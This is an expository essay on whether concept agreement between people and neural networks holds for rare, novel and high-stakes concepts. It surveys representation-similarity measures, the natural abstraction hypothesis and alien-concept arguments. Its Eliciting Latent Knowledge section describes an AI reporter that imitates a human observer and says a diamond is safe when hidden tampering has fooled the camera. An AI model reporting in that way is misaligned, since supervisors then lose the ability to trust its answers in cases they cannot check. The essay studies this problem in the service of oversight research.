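# Whether human and AI agreement on common concepts extends to rare, novel and high-stakes ones

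## Concepts inside neural networks and how their agreement is measured

Neural networks that different teams train on different data often sort everyday things in similar ways, and partly as people do. Researchers do not yet know whether this agreement extends to concepts that are rare in training data, concepts that people do not have, and concepts on which a mistake could allow serious harm. The question matters most to supervisors, the people who must use their own concepts, with or without software tools, to judge whether an AI system's reasoning is dangerous.

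### Reading a concept from activations

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are the network's activations, and their pattern for a given input is the network's representation of that input. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compares two typical cases. DINOv2-base, a vision model that learned from images without labels, turns a photograph into 768 numbers, and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B turns a caption into 3,200. Any one of these numbers may not mean anything to a person.

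A concept is a distinction that a person or a network uses to group cases and draw conclusions about them. Someone with the concept "bird" groups sparrows with eagles and expects both to lay eggs. A feature is a unit or a direction in the activations that responds to one concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the usual example from image classification, where early layers may work as edge detectors and later layers become sensitive to parts of objects. A direction is a weighted sum of the 768 activations, with a fixed weight for each. If the sum is high for photographs that show a beak and low for the rest, the weights define a beak feature.

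Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads one concept from the activations. For example, a researcher might run 1,000 photographs through the network, half of which show a bird, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot f(x) + b$ is positive for the bird photographs and negative for the others, where $f(x)$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$. If the rule also works on new photographs, the activations carry information about whether a photograph shows a bird, but the network may not use that information. To train a probe, the researcher must also already have the concept and enough labelled examples of it.

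A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the labels. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

The $d_j$ are fixed directions, and training pushes nearly all of the amounts $a_j$ to zero for any one input. The dictionary can be larger than the list of activations because networks store more features than they have dimensions. This is known as superposition, and it causes some interference between features. For a photograph of a sparrow on a fence, perhaps thirty features out of 16,000 are active. The researcher looks at which other photographs activate each of them and guesses a label, such as "bird", "brown" or "wooden post". Some features get no convincing label. These may be noise, or they may respond to something for which people have no concept.

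Even a convincing label may misdescribe what an internal state represents. Landau and Keren raise an old problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be wrong. Correlation alone does not settle which. Landau and Keren look to theories in which what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The ambiguity matters little for dogs, since anyone can collect more photographs of horses at dusk. It matters more for a feature labelled "deception", because the unusual cases where two readings of the feature differ may be the ones a supervisor needs to get right.

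### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Convergence means that the representations of separately trained systems, or of systems and people, become more similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (images, text) are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data in place of the shadows on the wall.

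"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why neural networks' representations might converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

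They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and every observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one to an event. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best solution makes the inner product of two representations, which serves as their similarity, equal to

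$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

that is, to how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would have it, up to a constant. One-to-one observations preserve probabilities, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that sees only sentences end up with the same similarities.

The proof requires enough data and the one-to-one correspondence. The first condition is harder to meet for rare concepts, since a handful of occurrences gives a poor estimate of the ratio. Abstract concepts make the second harder to meet. Huh and colleagues discuss a counterexample from their anonymous reviewers, who asked what picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech."

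One test compared how 78 vision models represented 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. The models that did well on more of 19 standard classification tasks also represented the photographs more alike. A second test compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia, using the images for the vision models and their captions for the language models. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. In a smaller study of 20 colour words, the distances between colours in language models resembled the distances people perceive. All of these tests used everyday material, and none singled out rare or dangerous concepts.

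Huh and colleagues restrict the argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, and acknowledge that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. They also note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The results of tests since 2024 vary. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports support for the hypothesis in models that predict how a scene will change. Koepke and colleagues find much narrower agreement, as do Gröger, Wen and Brbić in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

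### Three measures of similarity

Two networks can't be matched number by number, because the fifth activation in one doesn't correspond to the fifth in the other, and the lists of activations differ in length. *Representational geometry*, a neuroscience article, describes a method that avoids this problem. Researchers build a table for each system showing how differently it represents the items in every pair, then compare the tables, so they don't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit.

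The same method can be used to compare people with neural networks. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* presents a table of similarities between 1,854 objects, based on people's choices of the odd one out among three. The similarity of two objects is the probability that the third object is chosen as the odd one out, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. The paper compares this table with recordings of brain activity, but the table could also be compared with one from a neural network.

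The simplest measure, and the one on which Huh and colleagues mainly rely, is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap. For each test item, find the $k$ most similar other items according to each model, count the shared ones and divide by $k$. The score is the average over all $n$ items:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

For example, with $k = 2$, the nearest neighbours of "sparrow" might be robin and finch in model A, and robin and eagle in model B. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. Adding fifty species of sparrow to the test set may change model A's two nearest neighbours to sparrows with similar plumage, and model B's to sparrows that live in similar places. The overlap can then drop to 0, even though neither model has changed and both still class all these species as birds.

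The two models agree on coarse structure (the broad categories) and disagree on fine structure (the ordering of similar cases), and the test set determines which of these the score measures. Koepke and colleagues give an example with cars. In a sparse collection, both models return the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. In a dense one, the vision model returns a car in the same pose and the language model returns a caption about the same make of car, so their answers differ even though both are reasonable.

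The score should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. For two unrelated models, this is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k = 10$ and 1,024 items. The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between language and vision models was 0.16. This is about sixteen times the chance level, but it means the models share fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

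Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks all pairs of items from most to least similar in each of two models, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. Only the order matters, so if robins are slightly closer to sparrows than eagles are in one model, and much closer in the other, RSA treats the models as agreeing on this comparison.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), keeps the sizes. Subtract the average from each model's activations, and write the results as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per item. The linear version is

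$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when pairs with a large inner product in one model also have a large one in the other, and the directions along which the items vary most dominate it.

CKA, RSA and nearest-neighbour overlap can give very different scores for the same two models, as an invented example shows. There are eight items, four birds and four vehicles, and each model has two activations. In both models the first activation is 10 for a bird and −10 for a vehicle. The second is either 1 or −1. Model A gives sparrow and robin one value and eagle and hawk the other, while model B pairs sparrow with eagle and robin with hawk. The vehicles are also paired differently in the two models.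 CKA is 0.9999, because the difference between birds and vehicles is much larger than any other. RSA, on cosine distances, is about 0.76. Nearest-neighbour overlap with $k = 1$ is exactly 0, because no item has the same closest neighbour in both models. How similar the two models are therefore depends on whether one compares broad categories or the distinctions within them.

Huh and colleagues chose to compare nearest neighbours partly because CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. They argue that it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is reasonable for finding out whether models share some structure, but a supervisor who needs to know whether two concepts match exactly has more reason to worry about what a measure leaves out.

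Raw scores can also mislead because, as Gröger and colleagues show, CKA between unrelated representations is above zero and grows with the number of activations relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep models because more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the pairing between the two sets of items many times, recomputing the score for each shuffle, and setting a cut-off $\tau$ that chance scores exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or zero if the raw score $s$ falls below $\tau$. When the raw score is the best match among many layers, each shuffled score must also be the best match among those layers.

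All three measures compare models' internal representations. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes this from functional similarity, which compares outputs. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models agree in function although their internal representations do not align, so identical answers are weak evidence of identical concepts.

### Rare, novel and high-stakes concepts

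A rare concept is one that people have but that seldom appears in the training data. A novel concept is one that a system uses but that people have no word or established idea for. A concept is high-stakes if a supervisor who misread it could fail to prevent serious harm, however common the concept is.

Rare, novel and high-stakes concepts are different categories. People already have rare concepts but lack novel ones, so no concept is both. Either kind can be high-stakes or low-stakes. The plumage of an obscure bird is a rare concept, and nobody is hurt if a supervisor misreads it. Deception is a common concept that appears throughout novels, court reports and the news, and misreading it could be disastrous.

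| | Harmless if misread | Serious harm if misread |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Sparrow | Deception |
| Rare | Plumage of an obscure bird | Signs that someone has deliberately weakened an encryption routine |
| Novel | A board-game pattern that a system uses and no player has noticed | A way round a safeguard that no security expert has thought of |

A concept's rarity depends on the training set, and a concept that is rare there may be routine for a specialist. A novel concept stops being novel once people learn it.

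Rare, novel and high-stakes concepts are hard to measure for different reasons. A researcher studying a rare concept knows what to look for but has few labelled examples for training a probe. For a novel concept there is nothing to label, and a sparse autoencoder can at best find a feature that nobody can name. Deception, a high-stakes concept, has plenty of examples and a probe for it is easy to train, but the probe may miss the one instance that matters.

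The similarity measures do not account for any of this. Nearest-neighbour overlap gives every test item the same weight, so with 1,024 items, a complete mismatch on one lowers the average by only about 0.001. The drop is just as small when the mismatched item is the only one involving deception as when it is a sparrow, although losing the concept of deception matters far more to the supervisor.

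## The case that shared concepts extend beyond the everyday

Tests of convergence have mostly used everyday material, so researchers who expect agreement to extend to rare or novel concepts have to argue from what causes the agreement. If networks agree because of the structure of the world or how learning works, the same causes may apply to untested concepts.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

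John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed a detailed argument of this kind. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of one part of the world that keeps only the information relevant to distant parts. A litre of gas contains more molecules than anyone could track, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of its effects on distant objects.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth splits his hypothesis into three claims:

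- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that is relevant far away.
- These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries.

In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that small summaries must be available fairly often, or science could not work as it does. This is some reason to look for shared concepts beyond the everyday, since scientists have found such summaries for things nobody can see or touch.

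The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for minds that lack some concepts. In the discussion under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth imagines a prehistoric tribe near the equator that has no concept of snow because it never sees any. He claims only that natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, their notions can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If he is right, a supervisor needs only a few examples to pick out a rare concept in a network, because there are no near-duplicates to confuse it with.

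In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI systems to think in alien concepts. Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into a strong AI system's internal concepts. If it fails in an extreme way, the system could not even represent what its instructions mean, and people trying to read its internals would find weak correlations at best. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being basically right. Even if Yudkowsky is wrong, the concepts that don't translate could include the few that a supervisor most needs.

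### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one learner's concepts must translate into another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses a latent, a variable inferred rather than observed, to explain how the parts are related. Alice's latent might look nothing like Bob's.

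A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that, for anyone who knows $\Lambda$, one part carries no further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\, P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, with at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty left over:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

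The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk and, given that reading, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. In the exact case, where $\epsilon = 0$, suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For any fixed value of Bob's latent, the two parts are independent, yet each determines the value of Alice's latent, and the two values always match. Independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has just one possible value for each value of Bob's. When both latents are natural, the same argument works with Alice's and Bob's latents swapped, so each determines the other. In the approximate case, the uncertainty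 about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone.

This result is stronger than a similarity score because it covers any learner that meets the conditions, whatever its architecture. For rare concepts, much of the difficulty is the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Two language models can predict ordinary text about equally well and still disagree about an event that the text mentions a handful of times. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the learners must still find out which words refer to which latents.

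### How the guarantee weakens when instances are few

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits.

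The same calculation for batches of three flips, which is not in the paper, gives 0.77 bits of uncertainty and a bound of 1.54 bits. The median contains only one bit, so the bound rules nothing out.

The effect is easier to see when the latent is the bias itself, though this too is an illustration and not a result of Wentworth and Lorell's. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ flips of a fair coin is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. When 1,000 flips are split into halves, each half estimates the bias with a standard error of about 0.02, so the halves nearly agree. With four flips, each half's standard error is about 0.35. Each half can then estimate only 0, 0.5 or 1, and the halves disagree five times out of eight. Redundancy is weaker with four flips, but mediation holds perfectly in both cases because the flips are independent given the bias.

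The theory's supporters accept this. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* splits 1,000 die rolls in the same way, provided that 500 rolls give a reasonably precise estimate. *Natural Latents The Concepts*, a less technical companion to the theory, gives three coin flips as an example with no natural latent. When a reader asked how three flips differ fundamentally from 1,000, the reply was that the bounds for three are "just much worse". For the concept of a dog, the post uses sets of 1,000 or 10,000 random dogs as the parts, because a single dog might have three legs.

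If the parts are the cases that two learners have seen, the coin example suggests that the guarantee covers common concepts far better than rare ones. But a concept can be rare as a share of the training data and still have many instances. One that comes up once in ten million words comes up a million times in ten trillion, although copies of the same article don't count as independent flips. A single instance can also contain a lot of redundancy. *Natural Latents The Concepts* points out that people can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome. A rare animal also has a face, fur and a genome, so two learners may agree that a new specimen belongs to the species even if they have poor estimates of what is typical of it.

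Neither reply helps much with quantities dominated by a few extreme cases. A commenter on the post gives the examples of pandemics and earthquakes, where realistic samples aren't enough to estimate the average reliably. They can still be enough to estimate the tail index, which describes how quickly probability falls as size grows. Two learners could therefore agree on the general pattern of disasters but disagree about how much damage to expect from them.

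### Three pressures on neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns idealised learners, while Huh and colleagues give three reasons why real networks should converge: many tasks, large capacity and a preference for simple solutions. These reasons differ in how well they cover rare cases.

The argument from many tasks gives little direct reason to expect agreement on a rare concept, because a handful of examples rules out few representations. It may still apply indirectly if many tasks depend on the concept. For example, representing deliberate sabotage would help a network predict both source code and security reports, even if neither mentions it often. If no other task depends on the concept, two networks can fit the same training data and still treat new instances differently.

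A large network can store distinctions that a smaller one would have to drop. It is also more likely to reach the "best" representation, but "best" here means having the lowest average error. A concept that affects one example in ten million contributes almost nothing to that average unless the errors on it are enormous, so two networks can both come very close to the optimum and still represent that concept differently.

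The preference for simple solutions is the most promising of the three because it matters most when data are scarce. If four examples fit both a simple rule and a complicated one, two networks with the same preference will learn the simple rule and extend it to new cases in the same way. But a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. The simplest way to handle a rare concept may also be to merge it with a common one, in which case two networks would agree because both miss the distinction a supervisor needs.

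### Building unfamiliar concepts from familiar parts

A learner that already has the parts of a concept may not need many instances of it. *Natural Latents The Concepts* starts from how easily people learn words. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megabyte images, and a rule that sorts them arbitrarily into "dog" and "not dog" would take about that many labelled examples to specify. People usually grasp what "dog" means from one to five examples. They must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word, and they can only have formed that list by noticing patterns without labels.

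A commenter adds that the list is short because concepts form hierarchies. Someone learning "dog" already knows what objects, animals, heads and legs are, and has to notice only a few differences from other mammals. The same should hold for a rare concept such as an okapi, which a person can picture fairly well from "a short-necked relative of the giraffe with striped legs". It should also hold for the weakened encryption routine, since encryption, weakness and intention are all common ideas. If people and networks share the parts, they may be able to share a new combination without having seen many instances of it.

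Natural latents can make this precise. Another commenter on the post considers firs, acacias and elms. No single latent makes all individual trees independent, because two firs share features that an acacia lacks. But firs can have one natural latent and acacias another, and "tree" is then a natural latent over those latents. Wentworth and Lorell plan to build richer structures like this from natural latents and extend the guarantee to those structures.

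They have not yet done so, and the approach is hard to apply to some concepts. The commenters give the example of a tiny machine in which every atom has a precise place. One arm's position might be consistent with both mining and rapid travel, so a person has to see many parts together to know what the machine is doing. Redundancy fails here because no small part reveals the state of the whole. The person who replied agreed that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions and called the problem an active topic. This matters for dangerous plans, which may consist of steps that each look harmless.

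Shared parts also don't determine which combinations a learner will form. One reader notes that "dog", "three-legged dog" and "grey three-legged dog" could all be natural latents over suitable sets of dogs, and that no system can learn every such combination. A combination that no person has had reason to form might be useful to a network.

Combinations can also be too large for a person to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the typical DNA sequence of a kind of tree. People can refer to the sequence, discuss it and work out how to estimate it without knowing what it contains. A supervisor might refer to an AI system's concept in the same way. That is enough to ask questions about the concept, but it may not be enough to judge whether a plan that uses it is safe.

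### Training on human text

The arguments so far would apply even to a network that had never encountered anything made by people. But large language models learn mainly from human writing, which is a more direct reason to expect shared concepts. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is pretty much false but is still optimistic for this reason. A system that has to predict the English caption under a picture must represent the picture in terms of English concepts.

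This argument covers rare concepts as long as someone has written about them in enough detail. Huh and colleagues found some evidence that detail matters, since language models agreed more with vision models on long image captions than on shortened versions of them. The argument also covers high-stakes concepts such as deception, because anyone who predicts what people will say and do needs to know when they are lying. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Lucius Bushnaq extends the point to values that people state but fail to live up to. He compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the correct answer.

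A model that has learned a human concept will also have learned similar ones. As one commenter on *Natural Latents The Concepts* points out, "good" may be a natural abstraction, but so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad". A model needs both to predict human text. The supervisor still has to find out which one the model is using, and can't tell from examples where both concepts give the same answer.

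Human text gives the least support for novel concepts, because nobody has written about them. The optimistic commenter on captions also raises this problem. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people today may likewise lack concepts that an AI system will invent. However, people who lacked the concept of zero were able to learn it, so the example is not discouraging.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

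If training on human text explains most of the agreement, the agreement may not hold when the training changes. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates two ideas that it says are bundled together in work on natural abstractions: that the world supports small summaries useful in many contexts, and that different learners arrive at the same summaries. The post accepts that learners converge but attributes this to similar data and pressures, such as the need to compress information, and does not treat it as proof that the concepts lie mostly in the structure of the world.

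The comparison is with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because both needed to move fast through water. But that body shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which also hunt in the sea but have no spine, look very different.

On this account, humans and AI systems should agree on concepts to the extent that they share the conditions that shape them. The post predicts that aliens subject to the same physics would discover arithmetic and geometry. If they lived at a similar scale to people, they would probably have categories like "container" and "obstacle", and if they studied human data, they would pick up "money" and "promise". Rare concepts that people have written about are covered by these shared conditions. When a system forms a novel concept by practising a task no human performs, it shares only the more basic conditions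 with people.

The post's main example comes from image classifiers, which agree with people about ordinary photographs. But an attacker can add noise that a person barely notices and make a network confidently classify an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. The changes needed to fool these networks made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. Networks could therefore learn the human-like concept from ordinary internet images, but whether they did depended on their design. This difference appeared on unusual images but not on ordinary ones, so judging rare cases by common ones is risky.

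Some readers replied that the distinction is less sharp than it looks. They argued that wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit the ways to fly, and that learners may likewise converge because of structure in the world. This explanation is plausible for wings and temperature, but it is harder to apply to concepts that depend on human society, where shared data alone could produce agreement.

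Most existing evidence can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because the networks studied learned from similar human data with similar methods. In *The Plan*, the 2025 update on their research programme, Wentworth and Lorell expect to learn about abstraction by checking their mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, but success there would not settle the question for social concepts either.

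*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* presents goodness as the most worrying case. Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, has led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is only convergent, the model and its supervisors could agree in a very large number of cases but diverge once strong optimisation, including further reinforcement learning, acts on the differences. The paper leaves open whether the concept is natural or only convergent.

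## The case that concepts diverge where human experience runs out

Researchers who expect concepts to diverge accept most of the measured agreement between networks and people. They doubt that it supports conclusions about cases nobody has tested. Their argument has five steps:

1. Researchers measure agreement mostly on common items, such as photographs of everyday scenes.
2. Those items dominate the average score, so a high score can hide disagreement on the rest.
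3. Two systems that agree on every tested case can still differ on untested ones.
4. Capable AI systems will act in situations that people have not met and can't fully check.
5. Supervision matters most in those situations, because ordinary testing will not reveal a mistake there.

The first three steps show only that the evidence is consistent with divergence. An argument that concepts probably do diverge must also explain why, and people who hold this view disagree about the cause.

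### What an average can hide

Suppose that 95% of the items in a test are common and two systems agree on them at 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 5% are rare, and agreement on them is only 0.1. The mean is

$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$$

The mean of 0.86 is just 0.04 below the score for common items, although the systems hardly agree at all on the rare ones. That mean is compatible with any level of agreement on the rare items, since a score of 0 on them would produce it if the common items scored about 0.905, and a score of 1 would if the common items scored about 0.853.

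Trends in average agreement are just as ambiguous. If larger models raise the mean from 0.86 to 0.88, agreement may have risen from 0.1 to 0.5 on the rare items or from 0.9 to 0.921 on the common ones. Huh and colleagues found that better models agree more on average, which is compatible with either.

Researchers can fix much of this by reporting the rare items separately. In a test of 1,024 items, 5% is about 51, and the standard error of a mean over 51 such scores is at most 0.07, which is easily small enough to tell 0.1 from 0.9. But researchers first have to think to include the rare items, and for novel concepts nobody knows which items to include. Even perfect reporting of averages therefore doesn't answer the third step of the argument.

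### Two reporters in a guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through an example of the third step. An AI system controls a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices that protect a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given its view so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

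Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look as if the diamond were safe. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict so accurately what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's activations. People can give reliable training answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

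Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where there is a diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. If $z$ is the predictor's internal state, $v$ the video and $a$ the actions, then

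$$T(z) = H(v, a) \quad \text{for every case in training}$$

where $T$ is the translator's answer and $H$ the simulator's. The two have the same training loss, so the data give no reason to prefer either. They part when a trick fools the camera completely: the translator's answer is that the diamond has gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

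The supervisor in this example would get the wrong answer even if the predictor represented the diamond and the room much as people do, and even if a similarity measure found excellent agreement between the predictor's representations and people's. The supervisor therefore needs both shared concepts and a way to read them that works in cases no one can check.

Training on harder cases rules out some reporters that imitate a human observer, but not all of them. Suppose there are a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. A human operator secretly uses flaw 9 to tamper with the vault and labels the result, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates this observer gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it. But a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, still gets a perfect score. It fails only when an attack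 uses something that no person understands, such as a property of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach the operator more science, which would bring some of those attacks into the training data. The same problem would remain for anything the predictor has learned and the assisted operator has not. Each remedy lets people check more cases, but the two reporters still agree on all the cases people can check.

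### Whether simplicity favours the translator

An optimist can point to deep networks' bias towards simple solutions. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to map the predictor's concepts onto people's. If training favours the simpler reporter, it should produce the translator, which should keep giving true answers in unfamiliar cases.

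Christiano and colleagues answer with a case in which a preference for simplicity favors the human simulator over the translator. The simulator stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, because it depends only on how people reason, but the translator may grow. Counting the people in a room takes only a short rule if the predictor represents solid objects, a longer one if it represents molecules, and a still longer one if it represents atoms or fields. Once the predictor passes some size, the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator.

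The two camps disagree roughly over whether the dictionary really grows. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a predictor that learns about atoms will also keep a compact representation of diamonds, and the translation of "diamond" need not get longer. Christiano and colleagues concede that their physics example isn't particularly realistic. They also describe a system that predicts society from principles about the spread of ideas, without ever representing what individual people want or believe. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the network's internal states are neither more detailed nor more general than human concepts and don't look like concepts at all.

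"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalising computation more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened in the vault, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator must reason afresh from the video. For the penalty to help, the training cases must be hard enough that the simulator's reasoning requires a lot of computation. Supervisors could also compare a reporter's answers about nearly identical plans, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering. Mentioning only the visible kind would expose a bad reporter, although a more elaborate one could keep its answers consistent.

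These counterexamples come from a deliberately strict method, in which one plausible failure is enough to reject a training strategy. They show that good answers on checkable cases do not guarantee good answers elsewhere, but they don't show how often training would produce the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason to think the problem was insurmountable.

### What the world constrains

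Observation can show that a prediction about an unfamiliar situation is wrong even if nobody understands the situation, so it can correct a system where people cannot. Two systems that both predict well in such situations must at least agree about what they will observe. This limits how far their concepts can differ and gives some reason to expect agreement beyond the cases in any test set.

In the vault, however, the constraint applies only to the predictor, which learns from the camera's later footage. The reporter learns only from people's answers. Accurate prediction requires the network to represent the tampering in some form, but not to report it in human terms.

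*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives three reasons why the world might also lead a network away from human concepts. There may be many equally good ways to group things, and which one a learner uses may depend on its needs and design. For some tasks, the most useful concepts may be ones people don't have. And the true structure of the world may be unlike the human picture of it, in which case a better learner would abandon that picture.

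The last of these complicates research on convergence. If all strong networks approach the same true picture, and that picture differs from the human one, they will increasingly agree with each other and disagree with people. Growing similarity between two networks would then not be evidence that a human supervisor can understand either of them.

These pressures are limited to some extent by the computation a system needs to develop new concepts and often to use them. Nobody needs quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that this limit will matter less as systems become more capable. Some advanced concepts also reduce the work needed to solve a problem, as when a mathematician recognises a new problem as an instance of a known structure.

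### Yudkowsky's view of alien concepts

Yudkowsky states the case for divergence most bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and last updated in May 2025. He writes that an AI system "is utterly alien on a staggering scale" and lacks thoughts built from the concepts people use. He says the contents of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, would very likely not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the raw numbers. He gives little argument for this there, but a neighbouring passage offers a reason to doubt that training on human text gives an AI human concepts. He argues that words expose only the surface of human thought, so text doesn't give a network access to the processes underneath.

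The essay also contains an argument that doesn't depend on alien concepts. A system that is better than people in some domain will consider options they would not think of, and it will act in a world they only partly understand. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone from the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. That person could not tell why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew at the time.

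But the same person knows what air and cold are. They lack knowledge of how gases carry heat, which a patient teacher could supply. This gap is easier to close than one left by a concept with no translation, but it is still a serious problem for a supervisor who has to approve a plan today. Yudkowsky thinks any plan powerful enough to make the world safe from dangerous AI would rely on facts people don't have, so they could not check all of its effects beforehand.

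In a 2024 comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (the disposition to let people correct or shut down a system) heavily reflective. Martin Randall, another commenter, noted that this was much milder than the essay's "utterly alien", but was not sure that Yudkowsky had changed his mind.

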